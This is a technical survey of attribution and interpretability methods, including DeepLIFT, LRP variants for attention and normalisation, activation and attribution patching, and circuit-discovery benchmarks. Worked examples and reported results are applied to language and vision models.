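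Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) made an early attempt to apply DeepLIFT to a transformer in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, which came from a student seminar at Saarland University. They explained how BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, answered questions about a paragraph. PyTorch could not attach backward hooks to BERT's complex modules, so they rewrote the backward pass themselves. In their example, the question is when Beyoncé became popular and the answer is "late 1990s". The scores concentrated on separators and punctuation in the early layers, and on the answer in the output layer. They don't state which rule they used for the products inside attention, or whether the scores added up, so their coloured texts are more of historical interest than evidence about BERT.

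Ali and colleagues worked out why gradient times input fails to add up in an attention head. Write $R$ for a token's gradient-times-input score, and $x'_j$ for token $j$ in its role as the source of a query. If the scores $q$ and the representations $x$ both average to zero under the attention weights, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{\cdot j},\, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

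The left side is the total over the head's inputs, and the first term on the right is the total over its outputs. The last term is the error, which depends on the covariance between the scores $q$ and the representations. Some covariance is likely because the network computes the scores from the representations. Some heads can therefore get too much credit and others too little.

They again hold the attention weights constant. For the explanation, the head is then a weighted sum, with the attention weights in place of learned weights. In code, the programmer detaches the attention weights so that no gradient flows through them, then runs gradient times input as usual. This takes no longer than ordinary gradient times input, and usually less time, because the backward pass skips part of the network.

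AttnLRP (2024) sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. It gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value, then later divides the weight's share equally between query and key. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that ordinary software can run AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input, because only the products, normalisation layers and activation functions need changes. Halving the gradient at each product splits its relevance equally. DeepLIFT's symmetric rule gives the same halves whenever both factors are zero on the reference, but attention weights add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, and in practice the two rules differ.

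Suppose a token attends to two others whose values are 10 and 0 on both the reference and the actual input. On the reference the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the head outputs 5. On the actual input they are 0.9 and 0.1, so it outputs 9.

| Rule | Quantity divided | Share of the values | Share of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held constant | output of 9 | 9 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | output of 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
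| Symmetric product rule | rise of 4 | 0 | 4 |

The values did not change between the two runs, so the rise of 4 comes entirely from the shift of attention. A method that holds the attention weights constant can't show this. It explains the network given the attention pattern that occurred, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts it, but not why that pattern occurred. In a question-answering model, the words of the question may matter mainly because they direct attention to the right sentence. With constant attention weights, they get credit only for the content they pass on.

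### The softmax

Following attention further back means going through the softmax, and this introduces errors of its own. AttnLRP's rule for a score $q_i$ with attention weight $p_i$ is

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Bigl(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_{k} R(p_k)\Bigr).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* derives this formula by applying gradient times input to the softmax, so it has the usual weakness of a local slope. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule assigns 0.24 to the first score and 0 to the second, so most of the relevance is lost. Scores of 7 and 5 produce the same weights, but the rule then assigns them 0.83 and −0.60. DeepLIFT doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores in this way, because a constant added to all of them in both the input and reference runs cancels out.

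*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes two further problems. If all the scores are equal, the softmax still outputs equal, nonzero weights, and LRP spreads relevance over them even though they are only the softmax's default output. If the scores are large but similar, the local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing one input. The paper compares AttnLRP with the constant-weight approach on BERT models that classify film reviews. Holding the weights constant better matched the effect of removing single inputs, mostly because of the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's treatment of products could be more useful in the early ones. AttnLRP does better on other tests, which insert or delete many inputs in order of their relevance scores, so neither approach is clearly preferable.

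As the comparison of equivalent networks showed, LRP's scores for a product of three factors also depend on the grouping. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 for $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4 = 24$, but 12, 6 and 6 for $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4) = 24$. The same choice arises in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, where programmers can multiply the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first. In the same paper, the scores from the two groupings were not fully correlated for such models trained on handwritten digits.

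Grouping matters more as LRP moves towards rules for elementary operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that writing a rule for every type of layer is unsustainable because researchers keep inventing new types. Most layers consist of the same few operations, such as sums, products and exponentials, so a rule for each operation would cover future architectures too. DeepLIFT can treat a softmax this way by applying the Rescale rule to the exponentials and to the reciprocal of their sum, then the product rule to the multiplication of the two. This saves a lot of programming, but the scores then depend on which elementary operations a layer uses.

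### Normalisation

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps activations in a stable range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift usually follow, but the Linear rule covers both.

Take two activations, 4 and 0. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2, so LayerNorm outputs 1 and −1, ignoring $\epsilon$. Activations of 2 and 0 give exactly the same outputs. In general, multiplying all the activations by the same positive number changes nothing, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the gradient-times-input scores add up to zero. Ali and colleagues prove that with $\epsilon$ included, the fraction of relevance that gets through is

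$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

With a variance of 4 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, this is about 2.5 millionths. They call the effect a relevance collapse and fix it by treating the standard deviation as a constant, which turns LayerNorm into a weighted sum. The first output, 1, is then $0.5 \cdot (4 - 2)$, and the first activation gets all of it.

Treating the standard deviation as constant leaves out how an activation affects the others by changing the scale they share. One very large activation shrinks the normalised values of all the rest, but none of that effect is attributed to it. DeepLIFT's contributions would also add up to the wrong total. If the first activation rises from 2 on the reference to 4 on the actual input, its centred value rises from 1 to 2. Multiplying this rise by the actual scale of 0.5 would suggest that the output rose by 0.5, when it actually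 stayed at 1.

Kakati and Puhan's MambaLIFT solves this by breaking LayerNorm into steps that DeepLIFT can handle:

1. Subtracting the mean is a weighted sum, so the Linear rule applies.
2. The variance is the average of the squared centred values. A square changes by exactly $(\xi^0 + \xi)\,\Delta\xi$, where $\xi$ is a centred value, so $\xi^0 + \xi$ is its multiplier.
3. The scale, $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}$, depends only on the variance, so the Rescale rule applies.
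4. Multiplying each centred value by the scale is a product of two factors, so the symmetric rule applies.

In the example, the centred value rises from 1 to 2 and the scale falls from 1 to 0.5. The product rule assigns a contribution of $1 \cdot 0.75 = 0.75$ to the centred value and $-0.5 \cdot 1.5 = -0.75$ to the scale. These contributions cancel, so the first activation correctly scores 0.

### Max pooling

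Max pooling involves no multiplication, but the 2017 rules don't cover it either. The 2016 preprint had a rule that gives the whole change in the maximum to the position that is largest on the actual input. The contributions add up correctly as long as that position's value differs from its reference value, but a position whose value rose can get a negative contribution if the maximum fell.

Suppose a window contains 5 and 1 on the reference and 0 and 3 on the actual input, the reverse of the earlier example. The maximum falls from 5 to 3. The preprint's rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, can also be applied to max pooling. It follows the straight line from the reference to the actual input and records the fraction of the line on which each position has the largest value. Here the first position has the largest value for the first 4/7 of the line, and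 the second has it for the rest.

| Rule | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 rule for a maximum | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Captum | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2016 rule for maxout units | −2.86 | 0.86 | −2 |
| Shapley values | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The ordinary gradient gives a total with the wrong sign. Under each of the other four rules, the contributions add up to −2, but the rules divide that total differently among the inputs. The 2016 rule for a maximum attributes the fall to the second position, although the value there rose. The last two rules are the most informative because they show that the second position made up for part of the loss.

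### MambaLIFT's rules for a whole network

MambaLIFT is the fullest recent extension of DeepLIFT to such operations. The network it explains, VMamba, turns the parts of an image into a sequence, reads the sequence in four directions, and updates a memory at each step:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t\, h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t.$$

This resembles the LSTM equation. The factor $\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of the old memory $h_{t-1}$ the network keeps, and $\tau_t$ and $B_t$ determine how much of the new content $u_t$ it adds. The network computes all these factors from the image, so none of them is a fixed weight. MambaLRP, an earlier LRP method for such networks, treats $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and the denominators of normalisation layers as constants. MambaLIFT gives the factors their own scores, so a user can see how much of a prediction comes from the content and how much from the network's selection of it.

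The surviving memory is a product of two factors and gets the symmetric rule. The new content is a product of three. For $y = abc$, Kakati and Puhan give $a$ the contribution

$$R_a = b^0 c^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2} c^0 \Delta a\, \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2} b^0 \Delta a\, \Delta c + \tfrac{1}{3} \Delta a\, \Delta b\, \Delta c,$$

and treat $b$ and $c$ in the same way. Each factor keeps the term that it causes alone, half of each term that needs two changes, and a third of the term that needs all three. These are the Shapley values of the product, and they equal the average over the three ways of grouping the factors in pairs. For $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4$ with a reference of zeros, each factor gets 8, regardless of the grouping. Kakati and Puhan are careful to limit the claim to this one product. The scores for the whole network are not Shapley values, for the same reason as with RevealCancel.

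The step size $\tau_t$ appears twice, because $\bar{A}_t$ also depends on it. MambaLIFT adds the multipliers from both places before going further back, as ordinary backpropagation does. For convolutions, it replaces the Linear rule with one from LRP, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the change in the unit's output and then rescales them to preserve the total.

Kakati and Puhan compared the sum of the contributions with its target at 138 points inside the smaller version of VMamba and 194 points inside the larger one. The worst relative error in double-precision arithmetic was $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$, and the median error measured against the output of the released single-precision model was about $10^{-7}$. Both are at the level of rounding. The sum of MambaLRP's scores differed from its own target, the logit, by 31% on the smaller version and 19% on the larger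 one. The comparison isn't quite fair to MambaLRP, because biases and LayerNorm's shifts absorb some of its relevance but cancel when a method uses differences from a reference.

Kakati and Puhan also planted four errors in their own code to see whether the checks would find them. One was a wrong derivative for SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, used when its input is the same in both runs. The totals stayed correct, because an unchanged input contributes zero whatever its multiplier is. The error was caught by another check, which tests whether the multipliers approach ordinary gradients when the reference is very close to the actual input.

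### Different maps with the same total

Kakati and Puhan then changed one rule at a time and compared the resulting maps with the standard ones on 1,000 images. They tried three alternatives for the product $\tau_t B_t u_t$. Nested rules group the factors in pairs. Sequential rules change the factors in a fixed order and assign each interaction to whichever factor changes last. The first-order rule omits the interactions. In a separate test, they varied the multiplier that carries contributions back through the memory, which is normally the average of $\bar{A}_t$'s two values.

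| Rule | Fraction of the logit difference explained | Rank correlation with the standard map | Relative distance from the standard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, three groupings | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Sequential, $u$ last | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Sequential, $\tau$ last | 1 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| First-order terms only | −0.007 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Memory, actual value of $\bar{A}_t$ | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
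| Memory, reference value of $\bar{A}_t$ | 1 | 0.54 | 1.26 |

A correct total does not single out one explanation. Checking the sum would catch the first-order rule, the only one in the table with a wrong total, but all the others would pass, including one whose pixel ranking has a correlation of only 0.54 with the standard ranking.

The size of the disagreement depends on where the choice occurs. Grouping three factors in pairs is wrong in principle, as the example with 6, 6 and 12 shows, but here it hardly changed the maps. The memory multiplier matters more, probably because it applies at every step. The first block of VMamba reads a grid of 56 by 56 positions, so a contribution can pass through thousands of these multipliers in a row, and small differences accumulate.

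The symmetric rules at least have a justification, since there is no reason to credit one factor in a product with more of the interaction than another. But this is an additional assumption about fairness, which summation-to-delta doesn't imply. Sarpong and Commey treat the rule for passing contributions through a network as one of five choices behind an attribution, alongside the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the meaning of an absent input. In MambaLIFT, the choice of reference made an even larger difference than the choice of product rule. With the ordinary Linear rule for convolutions, maps computed against a uniform average colour had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with those computed against a black image, and 0.22 with those computed against a white image. The average change in the logit was about 8.9 for all three references, and every map summed to its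 own change in the logit.

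## Scoring the internal parts of language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They score attention heads, neurons and other components, because scores for a prompt's tokens don't show which parts of a language model turned those tokens into an answer. They can overwrite an internal activation as easily as an input and measure the effect directly. But a language model has far more activations than inputs, so measuring them all takes even more runs than occlusion.

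### Activation patching on one prompt pair

The direct measurement is activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, demonstrates it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right continuation becomes "John". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test case. The procedure has five steps:

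1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value and let the run continue from there.
4. Record how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next activation.

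Nanda patched the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its output. In the early layers, the patch had its effect at the position of the changed name. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment tracks only what differs between the two prompts, so it can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, since both prompts call for a name.

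Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Patching either clean head into the corrupted run restores that answer, but patching one corrupted head into the clean run doesn't change it, just as removing one of two redundant binding sites left the DNA prediction unchanged.

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the metric. According to the guide *how to use and interpret activation patching*, most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of the method and little consensus on which to use. A patch's "true effect" is therefore always its effect for particular prompts, in one direction and on one metric.

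Each patch takes a forward pass. Nanda's prompt has about 15 tokens, which gives these counts for GPT-2 Small:

| Activation patched | Number per token | Forward passes for 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the start of each layer | 12 | 180 |
| Output of each attention head | 144 | 2,160 |
| Each neuron | 36,864 | 552,960 |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that patching every neuron in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 2.7 billion passes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies that number.

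### A first-order estimate

Nanda's shortcut, attribution patching, treats the model as linear around the run that receives the patch. Let $a$ be an activation in that run, $a'$ its value in the other run, and $M(a)$ the metric as a function of that activation. Then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

The score for each internal part is the gradient times the difference-from-reference, with a second prompt as the reference. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all of them.

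GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, or about 30,000 times fewer. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because one could first patch each head at all tokens together and then patch only the heads that matter token by token.

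The running example can stand in for a prompt pair, with the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 0) as the two prompts. The outputs are 7 and 2. The table gives the change in output from patching one activation into each run:

| Activation | Into the run on (2, 1): true change | Estimate | Into the run on (0, 0): true change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| $z_1$ | −6 | −9 | 6 | 0 |
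| $z_2$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The estimate is exact for $h_1$ because only a weighted sum follows it. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after their nonlinearity for a similar reason. The estimate is wrong for $z_1$ because a ReLU follows it and the patch moves $z_1$ across zero. In one direction the estimate is 1.5 times the true change, and in the other it is zero even though the output changes.

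DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier for $z_1$ is 2, which gives the correct −6 and 6, but DeepLIFT doesn't generally give the effect of a single patch. In the network $g$ from the comparison of equivalent networks, the inner ReLU for $x_1$ outputs 2 and DeepLIFT gives it a contribution of 2. Resetting that ReLU alone to 0 sends −1 into the outer ReLU, so the output falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. The two values differ because the Rescale ratio is based on the change between two whole runs, while a patch changes one activation and leaves its neighbours unchanged.

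### Where the estimate fails

On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the linear approximation agreed well with true patching for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in the model's first layer). Replacing the whole residual stream at a token is a large change, and it also changes the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. The first MLP layer seems to extend the model's table of word vectors, and a linear approximation is unlikely to describe a jump from one word to another.

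The gradient estimate can fail at attention even when the patch is small. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's in the clean run but equal to it in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted key lowers the first token's attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the softmax is saturated at 0.9997, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues saw this in the language model Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for a city's country. Many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

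Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from cancellation. A component affects the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

Cancellation can also make the true measurement misleading. When a patch disables the head in GPT-2 Small that normally copies the name, backup heads take over, so the measured effect may be small. A linear estimate would probably still flag the disabled head, which Nanda considers partly an advantage.

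### Recomputing the softmax and dropping gradients

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has a separate remedy for each failure they found. For saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example above, it would use the true fall of 0.5 instead of 0.003. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

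This repair comes closest to DeepLIFT, because it replaces a slope with a finite difference. But it computes that difference for a single patch, in which either the query changes while the keys keep their clean values, or the reverse. Everything after the attention weights still uses gradients.

To handle cancellation, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect of −9.99 passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average to about 0.9 instead of 0.01. Its closeness to the true value of 1 is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks irrelevant. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. DeepLIFT has no such step, although RevealCancel has the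 similar aim of stopping positive and negative contributions from hiding each other.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check each candidate with a true patch. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching components in random order, and fewer than methods that patch groups of components together. AtP\* needed fewer still. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, where a linear estimate might be expected to fail.

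The results concern how components were ranked, and don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes were. Checking candidates removes false alarms, but it can't recover an important component that the estimate ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper limit on any effect they might have missed. They recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. Dropping gradients helps less when effects are averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

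### Averaging gradients along a path

Researchers often also want to score the connections, or edges, between components. An edge carries one component's output into another's input, and patching it changes only that part of the second component's input. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges with the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

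*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match between the estimates and the true effects of patching. For edges in a model that completes Python documentation, $R^2$ was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in true effects. The fitted slope of 0.53 suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The paper traced the worst overestimates to curves that start steeply and then flatten as the activation moves towards its corrupted value.

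*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which, like Integrated Gradients, averages gradients at several points between the two runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common version that moves the token embeddings (the numbers that represent the words) in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, shared by all edges. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the number of passes therefore doesn't depend on model size, whereas more accurate patching methods need more passes as the model grows.

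If we moved $z_1$ alone from 2 to −1 in the running example, its gradient would be 3 for the first two thirds of the way and 0 for the rest. The average gradient of 2, multiplied by the change of −3 in $z_1$, gives exactly the true change of −6 in the output. This works for any smooth network, because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change. But each component would need its own path, and a single forward pass can already measure a component's effect directly. EAP-IG moves all the components at once, so its scores don't converge to the effect of patching one component, however many steps it takes, and DeepLIFT has the same limitation.

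### Replacing gradients with propagation rules

Relevance Patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) hold the denominators of normalisation layers constant and use the ratio $f(z)/z$ at each activation function. Where a model multiplies activations by a gate, they halve the gradient at the product. Their experiments used no special rule for attention. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

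They compared it with true patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The figures are Pearson correlations, where 1 means that estimates and true effects lie exactly on a rising straight line:

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | RelP | MLP outputs: gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
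| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The improvement is large for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where gradients did worst, and it takes no extra passes. It is less impressive on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the best correlation is 0.62. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that are all double the true values could still score 1.

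RelP's ratio $f(z)/z$ is the Rescale ratio with a reference of zero, so it doesn't use the nonlinearity's value in the other run, even though a forward pass has already computed it. In the running example, $f(z)/z$ at $z_1 = 2$ is 1, the same as the slope, so RelP would give the same wrong estimate of −9. Its gains must come from where its rules differ from gradients, in the normalisation layers, the gates and smooth activation functions such as GELU. Holding the normalisation denominators constant, which Nanda had already suggested, may account for much of the improvement in the residual stream.

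Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also scored the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations with a small number of active, more interpretable units. They tested Pythia-70M on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The features selected by RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those selected by Integrated Gradients with ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of that performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

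### Correcting for curvature

The newest of these comparisons takes a different approach. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the metric to second order:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Their correction adds the second, which a further backward pass can compute without writing out $H$. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

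Zhang and Wang find that most of the error arises in the rest of the network, after the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. If so, a repair such as recomputing one softmax can't remove most of the error. However, they didn't include AtP\* in their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

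The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the corrupted prompt has a random token in one position.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
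| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The five-step correction nearly removes the error for IOI on two of the three models. On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. The factual results are harder to explain, because Integrated Gradients and the correction both leave an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B. Integrated Gradients here follows a separate path for each head, so with enough steps it should approach the true effect, and so should the correction. Curvature along the path doesn't readily account for two different methods leaving about the same error.

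The correction should also be compared with running the patch itself, which takes one forward pass. By Zhang and Wang's count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt for one step, and ten for five steps. They didn't run Integrated Gradients on the larger models because it would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. A method that slow is a weak standard for judging how much compute the correction needs.

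They suggest saving computation by correcting only the heads with a poor reliability score, and report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. But the score is the size of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate, so calculating it for every head already means calculating every correction. The score seems more useful than the correction, because a true patch of a head with a doubtful estimate is exact and takes less computation.

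In an example from Zhang and Wang, a head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names ranks 7th by true effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Such errors matter most near the cut-off for including a head in an explanation. Further from the cut-off, attribution patching was already accurate without the correction, and found 95% of the top 20 heads.

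### Benchmarks of circuit discovery

A circuit is a set of components and edges that is enough to carry out a task. Agreement on single patches doesn't guarantee a good circuit, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test whole circuits. Their tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, on models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. A method ranks the edges, the benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$, and it patches all the others with values from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C_k$ is

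$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Larger values are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.

The benchmark summarises $f$ over many circuit sizes with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method scores well on CPR if it finds the parts that help the model answer correctly, and on CMD if it finds the parts that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

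Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on hidden test data from an open competition based on MIB. These are some of them, with true patching of every edge where it was available:

| Model and task | CPR: true edge patching | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
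| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | – | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | – | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1, harder science questions | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Averaging gradients over input embeddings improved CPR on all 11 combinations of model and task in the competition's results. On CMD it did better on four, the same on four and worse on three, including the harder science questions. The extra passes are therefore worth running to find components that help the model answer correctly, but their benefit is less certain for reproducing everything the model does.

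Some entries improved on EAP-IG by combining scores. The strongest on CPR averaged three versions of EAP with edge pruning, which learns which edges to keep, and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on IOI. Another entry resampled the training data to find and discard edges whose EAP-IG scores had an unstable sign, positive on some examples and negative on others. This worked well on IOI but raised the CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions to 0.45.

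True edge patching produced a better circuit than EAP-IG for GPT-2, but a worse one in both tests on Qwen-2.5. True edge patching measures the effect of patching one edge while all the others stay intact, but a circuit has to work with most of the other edges patched. Even exact scores can therefore rank two redundant edges too low.

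## How well one-pass scores predict the effect of a perturbation

In the running example, DeepLIFT gives the two inputs scores of 2 and 3. Resetting either input to zero lowers the output by 4, and resetting both lowers it by 5. The scores sum to 5, so they correctly predict the effect of resetting both inputs but not the effect of resetting either one alone. A network with thousands of inputs has too many combinations to test, so researchers test attribution methods on a sample of them, or on something easier to measure.

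It is hard to judge a method by looking at its maps. Ancona and colleagues point out that when a map seems wrong, the fault may lie with the network instead of the method, and that people tend to favour maps that match their expectations. The methods also give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

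### What each test does

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, compares sums of scores with measured effects. A method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every group $S$ of $n$ inputs,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}),$$

where $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with the members of $S$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies this for $n = 1$ by construction. Summation-to-delta with a reference of zeros is the same equation with $n$ equal to the number of inputs.

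Pixel flipping uses only the ranking of the scores. It replaces the pixels of an image in order, starting with the most relevant, and records how fast the output falls. A second run starts with the least relevant pixels. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the output curves of the two runs.

Both tests run the network on damaged images unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this. ROAR removes the highest-scoring share of the pixels from every image and trains a new network on the altered images, five times for each method and each share. If the new networks are much less accurate, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones did not.

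*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) keeps the input fixed and replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer down, then compares the new map with the old one. A method whose map stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. For a linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradients are the weights, so new weights must give a new explanation.

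### Removing groups of different sizes

These are the true and predicted falls in output for the running example:

| Inputs removed | True fall | Occlusion | DeepLIFT | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| both | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

No pair of scores is right for all three rows, because the first two rows require scores of 4 and 4, and the third requires them to add up to 5. The heart-attack unit that Dejl and colleagues describe has the same problem, because scores of zero correctly predict the effect of removing both symptoms but not of removing the second alone.

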